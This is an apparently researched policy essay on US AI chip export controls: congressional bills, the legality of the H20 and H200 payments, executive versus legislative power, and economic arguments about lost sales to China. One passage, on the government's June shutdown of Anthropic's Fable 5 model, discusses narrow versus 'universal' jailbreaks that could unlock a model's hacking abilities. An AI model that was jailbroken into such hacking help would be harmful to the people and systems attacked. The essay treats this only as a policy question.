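Companies also lobby Congress, and sometimes they win. Nvidia helped defeat the GAIN AI Act in 2025. In September 2026 a trade group whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google asked congressional leaders to keep chip tracking out of the defence bill. Roll Call noted that Anthropic was the only major AI company not fighting the bills. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since its Chinese competitors would use the chips.

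Congress also has officials whose consent matters most. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. If Nvidia had persuaded Scott to refuse, the other supporters might have had to drop the package.

What each office can do alone matters more than the number of offices. A committee chairman can block a new law but cannot repeal an existing one, while a Secretary of Commerce can both delay and loosen restrictions. Lobbying in Congress therefore favours existing law. That has helped Nvidia so far because chip controls have not been in statute. If Congress wrote them into law, Nvidia would need majorities in both houses to remove them.

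### The payments as a legal test

Supporters of a statute also appeal to Congress's constitutional power over foreign commerce. That power allows Congress to take back the authority it delegated in ECRA but does not require it to. The payments raise the narrower question of whether the executive has exceeded that authority.

ECRA bans licence fees, which posed an obvious problem for the 15% payment. In August 2025, the White House spokesperson Karoline Leavitt said that the Commerce Department was still working out "the legality of it, the mechanics of it", according to Tom's Hardware. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not mention the payment as a condition.

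Teter testified under oath that Nvidia had paid no fee on the few H20s it shipped, Gooding reports in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*. "There's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing," he said, citing the fee ban and the constitutional ban on export taxes. Teter had an obvious reason to distance Nvidia from an unlawful fee, and he did not speak for AMD, but his account fits what Nvidia told investors in 2025.

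The 25% charge has a firmer legal basis. Trump imposed it as a tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a different law on emergency economic powers does not authorise tariffs, but it observed that Section 232 does authorise duties.

But this tariff hardly touches ordinary imports. Trump exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and the public sector, among other uses. That leaves mainly the chips bound for China, which enter the United States only because BIS requires the test. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) argues that the government simply moved the point of collection from licensing to customs.

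In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service set out the likely defence, that the tariff is not purely a price for a licence. It might apply to some chips for domestic use, and it would not apply to chips made in the United States and sold to China. The first point is weak because the exemptions cover most domestic use. The second is stronger, since a company could in principle avoid the tariff by making its chips in America, but Nvidia's H200s are made in Taiwan.

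The Constitution bans any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State". Under Supreme Court decisions, exporters must pay general taxes, but the government may not tax goods for being exported. The Court has applied the ban even to a tax on insurance for export cargo. A "user fee" is allowed if it roughly matches the cost of a government service. In 1998 the Court struck down a harbour charge on exports that Congress had called a user fee, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* noted.

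The H200 duty would be hard to defend on that ground. It rises with the price of the chip, but an expensive chip doesn't necessarily cost more to test than a cheap one. The roughly $600 million due on Nvidia's one large quarter of sales to China would be nearly five times BIS's annual enforcement budget.

Bringing H200s into the United States to collect a tariff also created a problem for the government, because it made the chips American exports when they left. A court might decide that H20s shipped directly from Taiwan to China were never "exported from any State", in which case the constitutional ban on export taxes would not cover them.

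No court appears to have ruled on either payment. ECRA bars most legal challenges to export controls, but Dong argued that courts can still intervene when an agency violates a clear and mandatory prohibition, and that plaintiffs can still bring constitutional claims.

Dong also listed others who might sue besides Nvidia, including rival chip sellers, American customers whose orders take longer, and AI companies that compete with the Chinese buyers. Each would have to show that the unlawful charge caused its injury. A rival would have to argue that Trump would not have allowed the sales without the money. Huang's account of the haggling supports that argument for the H200. Teter's testimony makes the argument harder for the H20, because Nvidia kept its licences without paying.

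A state might have a simpler claim, since the charge reduces Nvidia's taxable profit. Suppose a state taxed profits at 8% and attributed 5% of Nvidia's profit to sales there. If Nvidia bore the full $600 million, the state would lose $600 million × 0.08 × 0.05, or $2.4 million. The charge itself would cause this small but specific loss, so the state would not have to prove anything about why Trump approved the sales.

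For now the dispute is mostly in Congress. In November the senior Democrats on the two tax-writing committees opened an investigation (Law360, *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*). In December Meeks accused the administration and Nvidia of "trying to do something illegal" (Shilov 2026, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*).

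The payments are mixed evidence for a statute. They suggest that the executive will look for a way around a limit it dislikes, but ECRA's fee ban is itself a statute, and nobody has yet enforced it. An outright ban on Blackwell sales would probably be harder to evade, because a shipment of chips to China can't be renamed the way a fee can. Congress could repeal the fee ban, but it could not cure every defect in the payments, because the prohibition on export taxes binds Congress as much as the President.

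### Why models need a different law

Anthropic also wants a statute, but mainly to limit what the executive can forbid. The chip bills would stop officials from approving certain sales, while the law Anthropic describes would let them stop the release of a dangerous model, provided they followed a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

In its statement on the June shutdown, Anthropic said the government's order failed that standard. Officials had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic distinguished this from a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. No tester had found one of those in Fable 5. The company suspects that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall, companies could hardly release new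 models.

Congress would find it harder to write a threshold for models than for chips. Anyone can calculate a chip's processing score from its data sheet. A model's danger depends on its abilities, its safeguards and what attackers can already do with other models, and all of these can change after release. A law could more easily specify who tests the model, what evidence the developer sees and how quickly the developer can appeal. Officials would still have to judge how much danger is too much, so a model law would leave them more discretion than the proposed chip ban would.

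eWeek remarked that Anthropic "kinda asked for this" by urging the government to block unsafe models, but conceded that the company had a good point about process. A company can consistently support a power and object to how officials use it, although Anthropic might well have objected to any process that took its best model off the market. AI Village, a community of AI security researchers, also asked for a better process. Its statement, *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), accepted that nations may regulate AI companies but called for a more grounded and transparent approach.

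The need to act quickly is a more serious difficulty. If officials discover that people are using a model to attack hospitals, they cannot wait for months of hearings. A statute could allow an immediate order that expires after a short time unless the government gives its reasons and the developer has a chance to answer them, as courts already do with temporary orders.

The executive could adopt much of this without Congress. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee in July that he expected the government to write more rules on releasing advanced models. Published rules would let developers see the standard in advance. But the Commerce Department could change them at will, and a developer that thought officials had misread the technical evidence would have little chance of getting a court to examine it.

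## The case for leaving controls to the executive

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, shared a social media post that attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act as an assault on presidential authority, and commented, "Correct." Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer, recounts the exchange in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* and disagrees with Sacks. Khawam points out that the President's power over commercial exports comes from laws Congress passed, so Congress can take some of it back. But Khawam also says Congress delegated the power for a practical reason, because the executive is better placed to make detailed decisions quickly.

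The White House had already lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, the 2025 bill that would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. Caputo and Curi reported that officials telephoned House leaders to urge them to oppose it. The White House's official position was less clear in 2026. That July, the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) objected to many limits on the President in the House defence bill but did not mention chip controls. This may not have meant that the White House accepted them, because senators were only then agreeing to add the chip measures to their own version of the bill.

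Kessler (2025), who now heads BIS, told senators at his confirmation hearing that Congress had given the agency "powerful legal authorities" and that it had to use them fully. O'Bagy, who leads AI policy at the industry group TechNet, wrote that BIS needs money, technical experts and better intelligence, and that Congress should supply those before it adds new mandates.

Other opponents of the bills have little faith in the executive, and their arguments are for fewer controls, whichever branch sets them. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, complained in *GAIN or Lose act?* that the 2025 bill would give more power to agencies and "unelected bureaucrats". Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer writing in CSIS's *Export Controls*, opposed expanding the controls at all and criticised the executive for using them to raise revenue.

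### When chips outrun the threshold

Chip companies release faster products every year or two, but Congress may take years to amend a law. Neuffer (2025), the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned congressional leaders that the GAIN AI Act would "codify and freeze already outdated technical performance thresholds".

For example, in 2022 BIS set a limit of 4,800 on a chip's processing score. The June 2026 version of the AI OVERWATCH Act uses the same number to ban sales to China of data-centre chips first marketed after 1 January 2026. The last two rows of the table assume that the best score doubles every two years from the B200's level, which is slower than it actually grew between 2020 and 2024.

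| Best Nvidia chip | Processing score | The 4,800 limit as a share of that score |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 96% |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 30% |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 13% |
| Hypothetical chip, two years later | 72,000 | 7% |
| Hypothetical chip, four years later | 144,000 | 3% |

In the last row, the law would still ban a new chip with one-thirtieth of the best chip's score. Whether that is a mistake depends on the ban's purpose. If Congress wants to restrict China's total computing power, it has some reason to keep the limit where it is, because a chip that scores 4,800 can do as much work in 2028 as in 2026, and a buyer can connect thousands of them. The limit is clearly out of date once Chinese factories can make better chips in large numbers, because American companies then lose sales while the ban denies China very little.

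A threshold can also be too loose, as the H20 showed, and another company may find a different gap. Under the June text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the two-year wait and the committee vote apply to tightening the limits as well as loosening them.

In practice, though, they would mostly stop BIS from loosening controls. Under the amendment, BIS could still refuse any licence for a chip below the ban's threshold. It could also send a company a letter, or add new chips to entry 3A090 of its control list, which would automatically bring data-centre chips under the new law's licensing requirements.

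A two-year wait looks less unusual when compared with the executive's own record. BIS replaced its 2022 thresholds after a year, but it has kept the processing limits it set in October 2023 while changing the related licensing policy. If those limits were already outdated when Neuffer wrote, officials could have updated them but had not.

The executive would also decide when the wait begins by choosing when to deliver its AI strategy. The temporary ban on sales depends on the same strategy, so an administration that wanted to sell chips would have two reasons to finish it quickly. But the administration would have to deliver it by 20 January 2027 to change the thresholds before President Trump leaves office on 20 January 2029. Khawam observed that the same timetable in an earlier version would take up most of Trump's second term.

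The December text reportedly cuts the wait to 18 months. If the wait starts when the bill becomes law, and Trump signs it at the end of 2026, BIS could change the thresholds from mid-2028. The present administration would then have about half a year to decide whether to allow Blackwell sales.

### Speed and expertise

BIS can act within hours. Its letters on the A100 in 2022, the H20 in 2025 and Anthropic's models in 2026 all took effect immediately, and no legislature could have moved as fast. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) thanked Kessler in August for clarifying that sales to Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence anywhere in the world. BIS clarified this through guidance, without a new law.

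But officials who can act quickly may not do so. If the disputed gap for Chinese subsidiaries abroad was real, it had been open for about a year before BIS issued the guidance. Legis1 reported that Bill Huizenga, a Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then asked Kessler whether the guidance let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had already obtained through smuggling or loopholes.

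BIS has been even slower to use a power Congress gave it in 2022 to stop Americans from helping foreign security agencies that spy on dissidents and journalists. It proposed rules in 2024, but in August 2026 the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026) was still asking Lutnick to finish them.

Critics of the AI OVERWATCH Act also say that congressional review would slow ordinary licensing. The Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* (2026), an opinion article, warned of "additional legislative gridlock". For most of the year, the notice period would add a month or less, a fairly small delay compared with the six months or more that Nvidia says its H200 applications took. The certifications would be a bigger obstacle, since officials might be unable to give them for the largest Chinese buyers.

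The speed argument is stronger for AI models, since the government may need to respond to a dangerous one within days. But the main chip bills don't change the Commerce Department's power to send letters about models. The argument is therefore a reason to be careful with a future law on models, but not a reason to oppose a ban on Blackwell sales.

The executive also has information that most members of Congress lack. Intelligence agencies may know that a Chinese buyer is a front for the military but be unable to explain publicly how they know. BIS engineers can judge whether a new chip design defeats the purpose of a threshold.

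Yet officials don't always use it. The June letter to Anthropic had no interagency review, and BIS licensed chips for Tencent despite the Pentagon's listing of the company. The June amendment would bring more intelligence into licensing by letting the Director of National Intelligence send Congress a separate assessment of how a sale would affect American leadership in AI.

BIS is short of experts too. Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at BIS, told a House subcommittee that it needed at least twice its budget, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023). In January 2026 Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) described BIS as "already stretched thin", with the H200 applications about to add to its work. A bill called the BIS STRENGTH Act would let the Commerce Department hire 25 technical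 specialists.

The staff shortage supports O'Bagy's request for money, but it weakens the claim that BIS knows enough to decide alone. More staff would help under either system, since a statute also needs people to enforce it, but a president could still overrule them.

### Room to negotiate

A president can offer to relax a BIS rule during talks with Beijing, but cannot promise to repeal a law. This was part of the administration's objection to the GAIN AI Act in 2025. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* reported White House concern that the bill would conflict with recent chip deals with China and with the administration's plan to sell American chips around the world.

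Chip access had some value to Beijing. Khawam writes that Chinese officials lobbied hard for better chips during the Biden administration. Khawam attributes Beijing's later resistance to H20 purchases partly to a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers and partly to a hope of getting something better, which came with the H200. If Khawam is right, Trump's quick reversal on the H20 encouraged Beijing to hold out for more. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, questions the strategy more broadly and argues that chip controls alone will not keep China from developing advanced AI.

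A legal ban can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that Blackwell chips are not on offer. The President could still bargain with H200 licences. The ban would be a problem if Beijing offered something very valuable for Blackwell chips, such as a verifiable limit on its military use of AI. The President would then have to ask Congress to change the law, and Congress might refuse or take too long.

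Allies matter because Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment that China needs to produce its own chips. Executive officials can meet privately with the Dutch and Japanese governments, share intelligence and adjust American rules in return for matching ones. In 2023, Wolf told the Senate Banking Committee that such outreach was needed.

Kessler took a different approach when he became head of BIS. He said in March 2025 that he would skip lengthy formal talks and tell allies which restrictions he wanted, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Democratic Lawmakers Fear BIS Will Harm Export Controls by Cutting Consultations* (2025). The MATCH Act also pressures allies. A later administration could drop Kessler's approach on its first day but would need Congress to remove a deadline in the act.

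### What licence notices reveal

Neuffer also objected that the GAIN AI Act would make applicants publish confidential information about their prices and customers. A competitor could use it to win business, and a foreign buyer might go elsewhere to avoid the publicity. Publishing the reasons for a refusal could do more serious harm, because if BIS explained that a company was secretly supplying the Chinese military, Beijing might work out who had told the Americans.

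The AI OVERWATCH Act would reveal less. Under the June amendment, BIS would send its licence notices and analysis to two congressional committees and would not have to publish them. Any resolution to block a sale could include only the buyer's name and the type and number of chips. This would keep prices and intelligence out of the resolution, but it could still publicly name a buyer before the sale went through.

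Some risk of leaks would remain because more people would see each application and the amendment's notice provisions set no special procedure for classified analysis. Congress could add one, since its committees regularly handle classified material. Keeping licensing inside the executive does not guarantee secrecy either, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's release of licence records in November 2026 showed.

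### Designs that share the power

Congress could set a minimum level of restriction and leave the executive free to go further. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) lists one such proposal, the SAFE Chips Act, which would require licences for advanced chips by law and deny them to adversaries. The June version of the AI OVERWATCH Act also works largely this way. This design addresses the worry that Congress would be slow to close loopholes, because BIS can close them first and Congress can update the law later. It also lets officials act on new intelligence about a buyer. But it doesn't help a president who wants to trade Blackwell chips for a concession, or a company bound by a threshold that has become too strict.

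A review process without an outright ban would meet those two objections more easily. Khawam sees a strong case for extending the notice-and-review system to the most advanced chips, with no emergency exception. Committee leaders could object privately, as they do with arms sales, and the executive could withdraw a proposed sale without a public defeat. No threshold would force BIS to refuse a harmless sale. But a president determined to sell could ignore the objections and veto any resolution. Khawam accepts that the system works only if the executive treats congressional oversight as legitimate.

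A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless Congress renews it, would address Khawam's warning that a ban can survive through "legislative inertia" after the reasons for it have gone. Supporters of the ban would have to make their case again using current evidence about Chinese chips. But Beijing and Nvidia would know how long they had to wait, and a dispute over an unrelated issue could let the ban lapse by accident. The reported 18-month period in the defence bill is not a sunset clause, because the ban would not expire when the period ends.

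Congress could also order BIS to recalculate the threshold every year using a published test, such as the best chip that Chinese factories can make in quantity. That would keep the threshold from becoming outdated and give companies some warning of changes. But officials could raise or lower the estimate of Chinese production to get the threshold they wanted. An outside review would make that harder.

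Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, have proposed a compromise on private "is-informed" letters. Their bill would send each letter through the normal interagency process and end it within 60 days unless BIS published the underlying restriction, according to *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security*, from Cramer's office. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a companion bill 43 to 1.

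The 60-day limit would have required BIS to publish the H20 restriction of 9 April 2025 by 8 June or let it end. The limit would not have affected the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which Lutnick withdrew after 18 days. The interagency requirement might have affected that order, because State, Defense and Energy would have examined the evidence before the models went offline. The requirement could also delay an urgent order, because those departments normally have 30 days to review a licence application. Congress could avoid most of that delay by letting BIS send an emergency letter first and requiring the other departments to review it within a few days.

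## The argument that lost sales slow American products

Much of the opposition to the chip bills concerns what the controls cost American companies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that selling chips abroad helps improve them. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), he described a "positive feedback system" in which developers write more software for Nvidia chips as more of the chips come into use, and better software sells more chips. He put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year and said half the world's AI developers were in China.

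The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose supporters include corporations, argues in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that the US market alone is too small to pay for the next generation of products. The Internet Governance Project adds that foreign revenue helps American companies hire talent. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes a worst-case "death spiral" in which lower sales lead to less research and weaker products, which reduce sales further.

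In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, so he is not asking to sell China everything. The disagreement is over how much selling lesser chips to China improves the next American product. Those sales could help by paying for research, lowering production costs or keeping developers on American chips. For AI models, foreign users could also show the developer what to fix.

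### Revenue that pays for research

Suppose a company always spends the same share of its revenue on research. Then:

**Research lost = sales lost × research share of revenue**

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) assumes that research spending across the American chip industry falls by the same percentage as revenue. The industry spent 17.7% of its revenue on research in 2024. It made $77 billion of its $318 billion in sales in China. If it lost all of its sales in China, it would spend about $14 billion, or 24%, less on research.

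That scenario goes far beyond the present controls, because it includes every memory chip and sensor that American companies sell to China. In ITIF's mildest scenario, in which the government only blacklists particular Chinese companies, research spending falls by about $1 billion.

The same formula gives smaller numbers for Nvidia. The company expects operating expenses of about $11 billion on revenue of $130 billion in its next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Those expenses include sales and administration, so research spending is at most 8.5% of revenue.

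| Case | Revenue including China | China sales lost | Research share of revenue | Research lost | Fall in research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US chip companies, 2024 (ITIF's full loss of China) | $318 billion | $77 billion | 17.7% | $13.6 billion | 24% |
| Nvidia over a year, losing a $50 billion Chinese market | $513 billion | $50 billion | At most 8.5% | At most $4.2 billion | 10% |
| Nvidia in its latest quarter, losing its licensed chip sales to China | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion | At most 8.5% | At most $0.2 billion | 2% |

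The middle row uses four times the $115.8 billion that Nvidia reported for its latest quarter, plus Huang's $50 billion. This generously assumes that Nvidia would win the entire Chinese market. But Huang's estimate dates from May 2025. If the Chinese market has doubled since then, as Nvidia's revenue roughly has, research would fall by about 18%.

Nvidia could easily afford to replace $4.2 billion of research. It made a profit of $65.3 billion in the third quarter and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's forecasts excluded China and that any sales there would be "a bonus", according to Fortune (2025).

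In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why Nvidia did not develop several very different kinds of chip at once. Huang replied that the company could, but that it had no better idea than its present design. His answer suggests that good ideas are scarcer at Nvidia than cash, although he added that he would put any extra money into the existing design.

Still, a company with plenty of cash may do less research when its market shrinks. Designing a chip costs about the same however many the company sells, so a project that is worth doing when the company can sell worldwide may not be worth doing when it can sell to only part of the world. Nvidia's profits do not refute this argument, because it is about the incentive to do research rather than the ability to fund it.

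There is good evidence for the incentive effect in other industries. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2022), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation*, studied French manufacturers from 1994 to 2012. Innovative companies tend to export more, so a link between exports and patents would not by itself show that exports lead to innovation. The economists therefore used changes in foreign demand that a company had not caused, for products it already sold in each country. When export demand rose or fell by 1%, patents on new inventions rose or fell by 0.81%. The response took two to five years and came entirely from companies with above-median productivity.

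Nvidia resembles the highly productive French companies whose patenting responded to changes in export demand. On the French estimate, a lasting 10% fall in Nvidia's export demand would reduce its patented inventions by about 8%. But the French companies faced ordinary changes in demand, while Nvidia lost one market as orders from the others rose sharply. Patent counts are also a poor measure of whether a particular chip comes out late.

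If lost sales slow American products, chip companies that relied heavily on China should have cut research or delayed products more than similar companies that didn't rely on it. With the French time lag, the effects of the October 2022 controls would appear between late 2024 and late 2027. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no substantial evidence of harm in an early look at 30 companies.

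### Production volume and cost

Chip factories get better with practice. As much as 90% of the output of a new memory chip may be faulty at first, and experience can bring that below 10%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured the effect using quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992. They had no direct data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. On average, each doubling of the total number of chips made so far cut the cost of a chip by 20%.

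**Unit cost = starting cost × (cumulative output)^−0.32**

The exponent is −0.32 because unit cost falls 20% when cumulative output doubles, and 2^−0.32 is about 0.8. If a company loses a fifth of its cumulative output, each chip costs about 7% more to make than it would have, because 0.8^−0.32 is about 1.07.

Nvidia could bear a 7% increase in production costs. Its gross margin is 74.8%, so it spends about 25 cents on production per dollar of revenue, and the increase would add less than 2 cents. The calculation behind the 7% figure also assumes that Nvidia makes its own chips, that the factory gains no experience from making other companies' chips, and that learning depends only on volume.

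None of those assumptions fits Nvidia well. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and it also learns from making chips for other customers. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) estimates a learning rate of about 22% for contract chipmakers such as TSMC, close to the older figure for memory. It also finds that experience with one manufacturing technology lowers the cost of others. If Nvidia bought half the output of a production process and cut its orders by a fifth, the process would lose only a tenth of its volume. At the 20% learning rate, that would raise costs by about 3.5%.

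Making more H200s also may not help with later chips. Irwin and Klenow found that learning carried over to the next generation in only two of seven generations of memory chip, and weakly. But Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that it carried over widely in another type of memory. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* adds that costs fall because engineers deliberately work on the faults, not simply because volume rises. TSMC might therefore make up for some lost volume by assigning more engineers to those faults.

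Selling more of a chip also spreads its one-time design cost over more units. This effect overlaps with the research calculation, because a company that loses sales can cut its research or spread the same research cost over fewer chips, but it does not suffer both losses in full.

Huang can use the learning curve to make a better argument about Nvidia's competitors. Suppose an American chip would reach a cumulative output of 100 units and a Chinese chip 20. If 20 units of demand move from the first to the second, the American chip reaches only 80 units and its cost is 7% higher, while the Chinese chip reaches 40 and its cost is 20% lower. The lost sales help the small competitor much more than they hurt the leader, provided that the competitor can get the machines and memory to make the extra chips.

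If volume matters, production processes that lost Chinese orders should be slower to reduce the share of faulty chips than similar processes that lost none. Profit margins are a poorer test. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% next quarter, but the launch of its Vera Rubin generation could raise costs by itself.

### Developers who write for the chip

AI developers rarely program a chip from scratch. Most use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and the many software libraries built on it. Huang told Patel that when a program fails, a CUDA user can be fairly sure the mistake is in the new code and not in the existing code underneath, because so many people have already used the existing code and found its faults.

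Developers also influence the design of later chips. Huang attributes much of the improvement from the H100's generation to Blackwell to designing the chips, networks and software together around new kinds of AI model, such as the "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. If Chinese researchers invent the next such method on Huawei's chips, Huawei may be the first to build hardware that suits it.

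Huang worries most about what happens outside China. Chinese companies publish many of the most popular open-weight models. If those models run best on Huawei's chips, a buyer in the Middle East or Africa has a reason to choose Huawei too. He said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if a new DeepSeek model came out first on Huawei. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) similarly argues that a programmer who trains on Chinese systems contributes less to American ones. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) adds that Huawei sells phones and other devices across much of the world, which could make a complete Huawei system more attractive.

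Patel doubted that software ties customers to a chip so firmly. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. By Patel's figures, five very large cloud companies provide 60% of Nvidia's revenue, and they can write their own low-level code. AI is also getting better at writing that code, since a computer can easily test whether a program is correct and how fast it runs.

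Huang replied that moving a model takes a lot of work, and that the cloud companies rent most of their Nvidia chips to outside customers. He said that thousands of smaller companies choose the platform that already has the most users.

The two sides are partly talking about different customers. A leading laboratory can pay engineers to adapt its model to another chip, while a small company usually chooses whatever works immediately. The developer argument is therefore weaker for the largest American AI companies and stronger for ordinary buyers abroad. It will weaken for both as AI makes converting software cheaper.

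One could test Huang's argument by measuring how long it takes before Nvidia's chips run a new Chinese model as efficiently as Huawei's do. A delay of a few days would hardly matter, but Huang would have a strong case if the delay lasted many months and led buyers outside China to choose Huawei.

### Users of AI models

A company that runs its own AI model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, can see which requests fail, which answers users reject and what they complain about, subject to its privacy rules. It can then fix the faults or use some of the examples in training. Chip controls affect this process only indirectly, but a restriction on the model itself stops it at once, as happened when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026.

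For common problems, losing some users makes little difference. Suppose a company estimates how often its model makes a certain mistake by checking a random sample of requests. The uncertainty in the estimate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so losing a tenth of the requests increases it by only about 5%, which a company with millions of users would barely notice.

The loss is more serious if the missing users ask for different things than the remaining users do. A model may handle English contracts well but Thai contracts badly, and more English requests will not reveal the problem. The company could hire Thai lawyers to test the model, but they would probably miss some of what thousands of customers would find.

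Castro notes that in the year after DeepSeek released its R1 model, people downloaded new Chinese models more than new models from any other country. This suggests that Chinese developers are gaining users, but they learn less from those users than the downloads suggest. Running an open-weight model on a private computer does not automatically send the developer any data. The developer learns from bug reports and from modified versions that users choose to publish, but does not see users' everyday requests, as Anthropic or OpenAI can.

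If foreign users matter a lot to improving American models, those models would fall behind in the languages and kinds of work that a restriction cuts off, while keeping pace elsewhere. The Fable 5 shutdown is a poor test of this because it lasted less than three weeks and affected American users as well.

### When another buyer is waiting

This argument assumes that a sale to China is an extra sale. "We have a shortage of GPUs," Huang told Patel in April 2026. He said that Nvidia generally fills orders first come, first served and does not raise its prices when demand grows. Under those conditions, a customer elsewhere would have bought the chip sold in China for about the same price. Nvidia would earn about the same revenue either way, and TSMC would make the same number of chips.

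Nvidia forecast higher revenue even without data-centre chip sales to China, which is consistent with this objection. During a shortage, Nvidia therefore loses little money or manufacturing experience from a ban. The ban changes which developers get the chips, but the customers who get them instead also write software and report faults.

Huang's best answer is that no bottleneck in chip production will last more than two or three years, because suppliers build factories when they expect enough orders. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in its latest reported quarter, according to secwatch.observer. If Nvidia could count on Chinese customers for a decade, its suppliers would probably build more capacity, and many of the Chinese sales would then add to sales elsewhere instead of replacing them.

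The shortage is therefore a good reason to discount the revenue and volume arguments for the next few years, but it does not justify a permanent ban. If buyers elsewhere no longer have to wait for chips and Chinese customers still want them, the ban will cost American companies more in lost sales.

### Other markets and the Chinese competitor

Sales to other countries could replace some of the revenue lost in China and would fund research equally well. In 2025 Huang was promoting large data-centre projects in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. ITIF's warning that the American market was too small was a criticism of both the controls on China and the Diffusion Rule's quotas on about 120 countries. The warning is much more convincing against worldwide quotas than against a ban on one country.

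China's developers would be harder to replace, if Huang is right that they are half of the world's developers. But he also points out that many Chinese researchers work at American AI companies, and they still contribute to American products.

Selling to China also helps Chinese companies learn, since their engineers can use Nvidia's chips to train models that compete with American ones. Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese companies still came to dominate electric cars and smartphones there. Huang answered that people can easily change car brands, but leaving a computing platform is hard. If he is right, sales would slow the move to Chinese chips but would not stop the Chinese government from paying companies to switch.

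Export controls can also lead foreign competitors to innovate. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. It compared Chinese companies that imported restricted goods with companies that imported similar goods just outside the rule. The affected companies increased their research spending by 49% and their patenting by 41%. This supports ITIF's claim that controls encourage Chinese innovation, but it does not show that the companies caught up. Some of the new research may only have produced substitutes for goods they could previously buy.

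If the controls were lifted, American companies would regain the money and developers only to the extent that Beijing let Chinese companies buy. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and could do the same with other chips.

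## What happened when Congress wrote export controls into law before

Congress has twice taken partial control of a large area of export policy from the executive. In 1998 it passed a law that treated every American satellite as a weapon, and the President could not undo it. In the 1970s it gave itself a chance to block large arms sales. The satellite law is the closer parallel to the proposed ban on Blackwell chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would handle weaker chips through a process modeled on arms-sales review.

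### Why Congress took over satellites

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed just after take-off with a satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted an explanation before they would cover more Chinese launches, so engineers from Loral and another American company, Hughes, reviewed the Chinese investigation. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), the Defense Department later concluded that the engineers had very likely led China to the real fault and had needed a licence to help. The worry was that the same advice could improve Chinese missiles.

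In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls, and critics in Congress blamed him for the leak. But Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* pointed out that the incident happened before Commerce took over. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, adds that the violations mostly concerned the rocket, which a Commerce licence for the satellite did not cover. The engineers would have needed separate permission whichever department licensed the satellite.

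Congress responded in the defence bill for 1999. *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* moved all satellites to the munitions list from 15 March 1999, along with "related items" such as fuel, test equipment and replacement parts. The law set no performance threshold, so a simple television satellite was treated the same as an advanced one.

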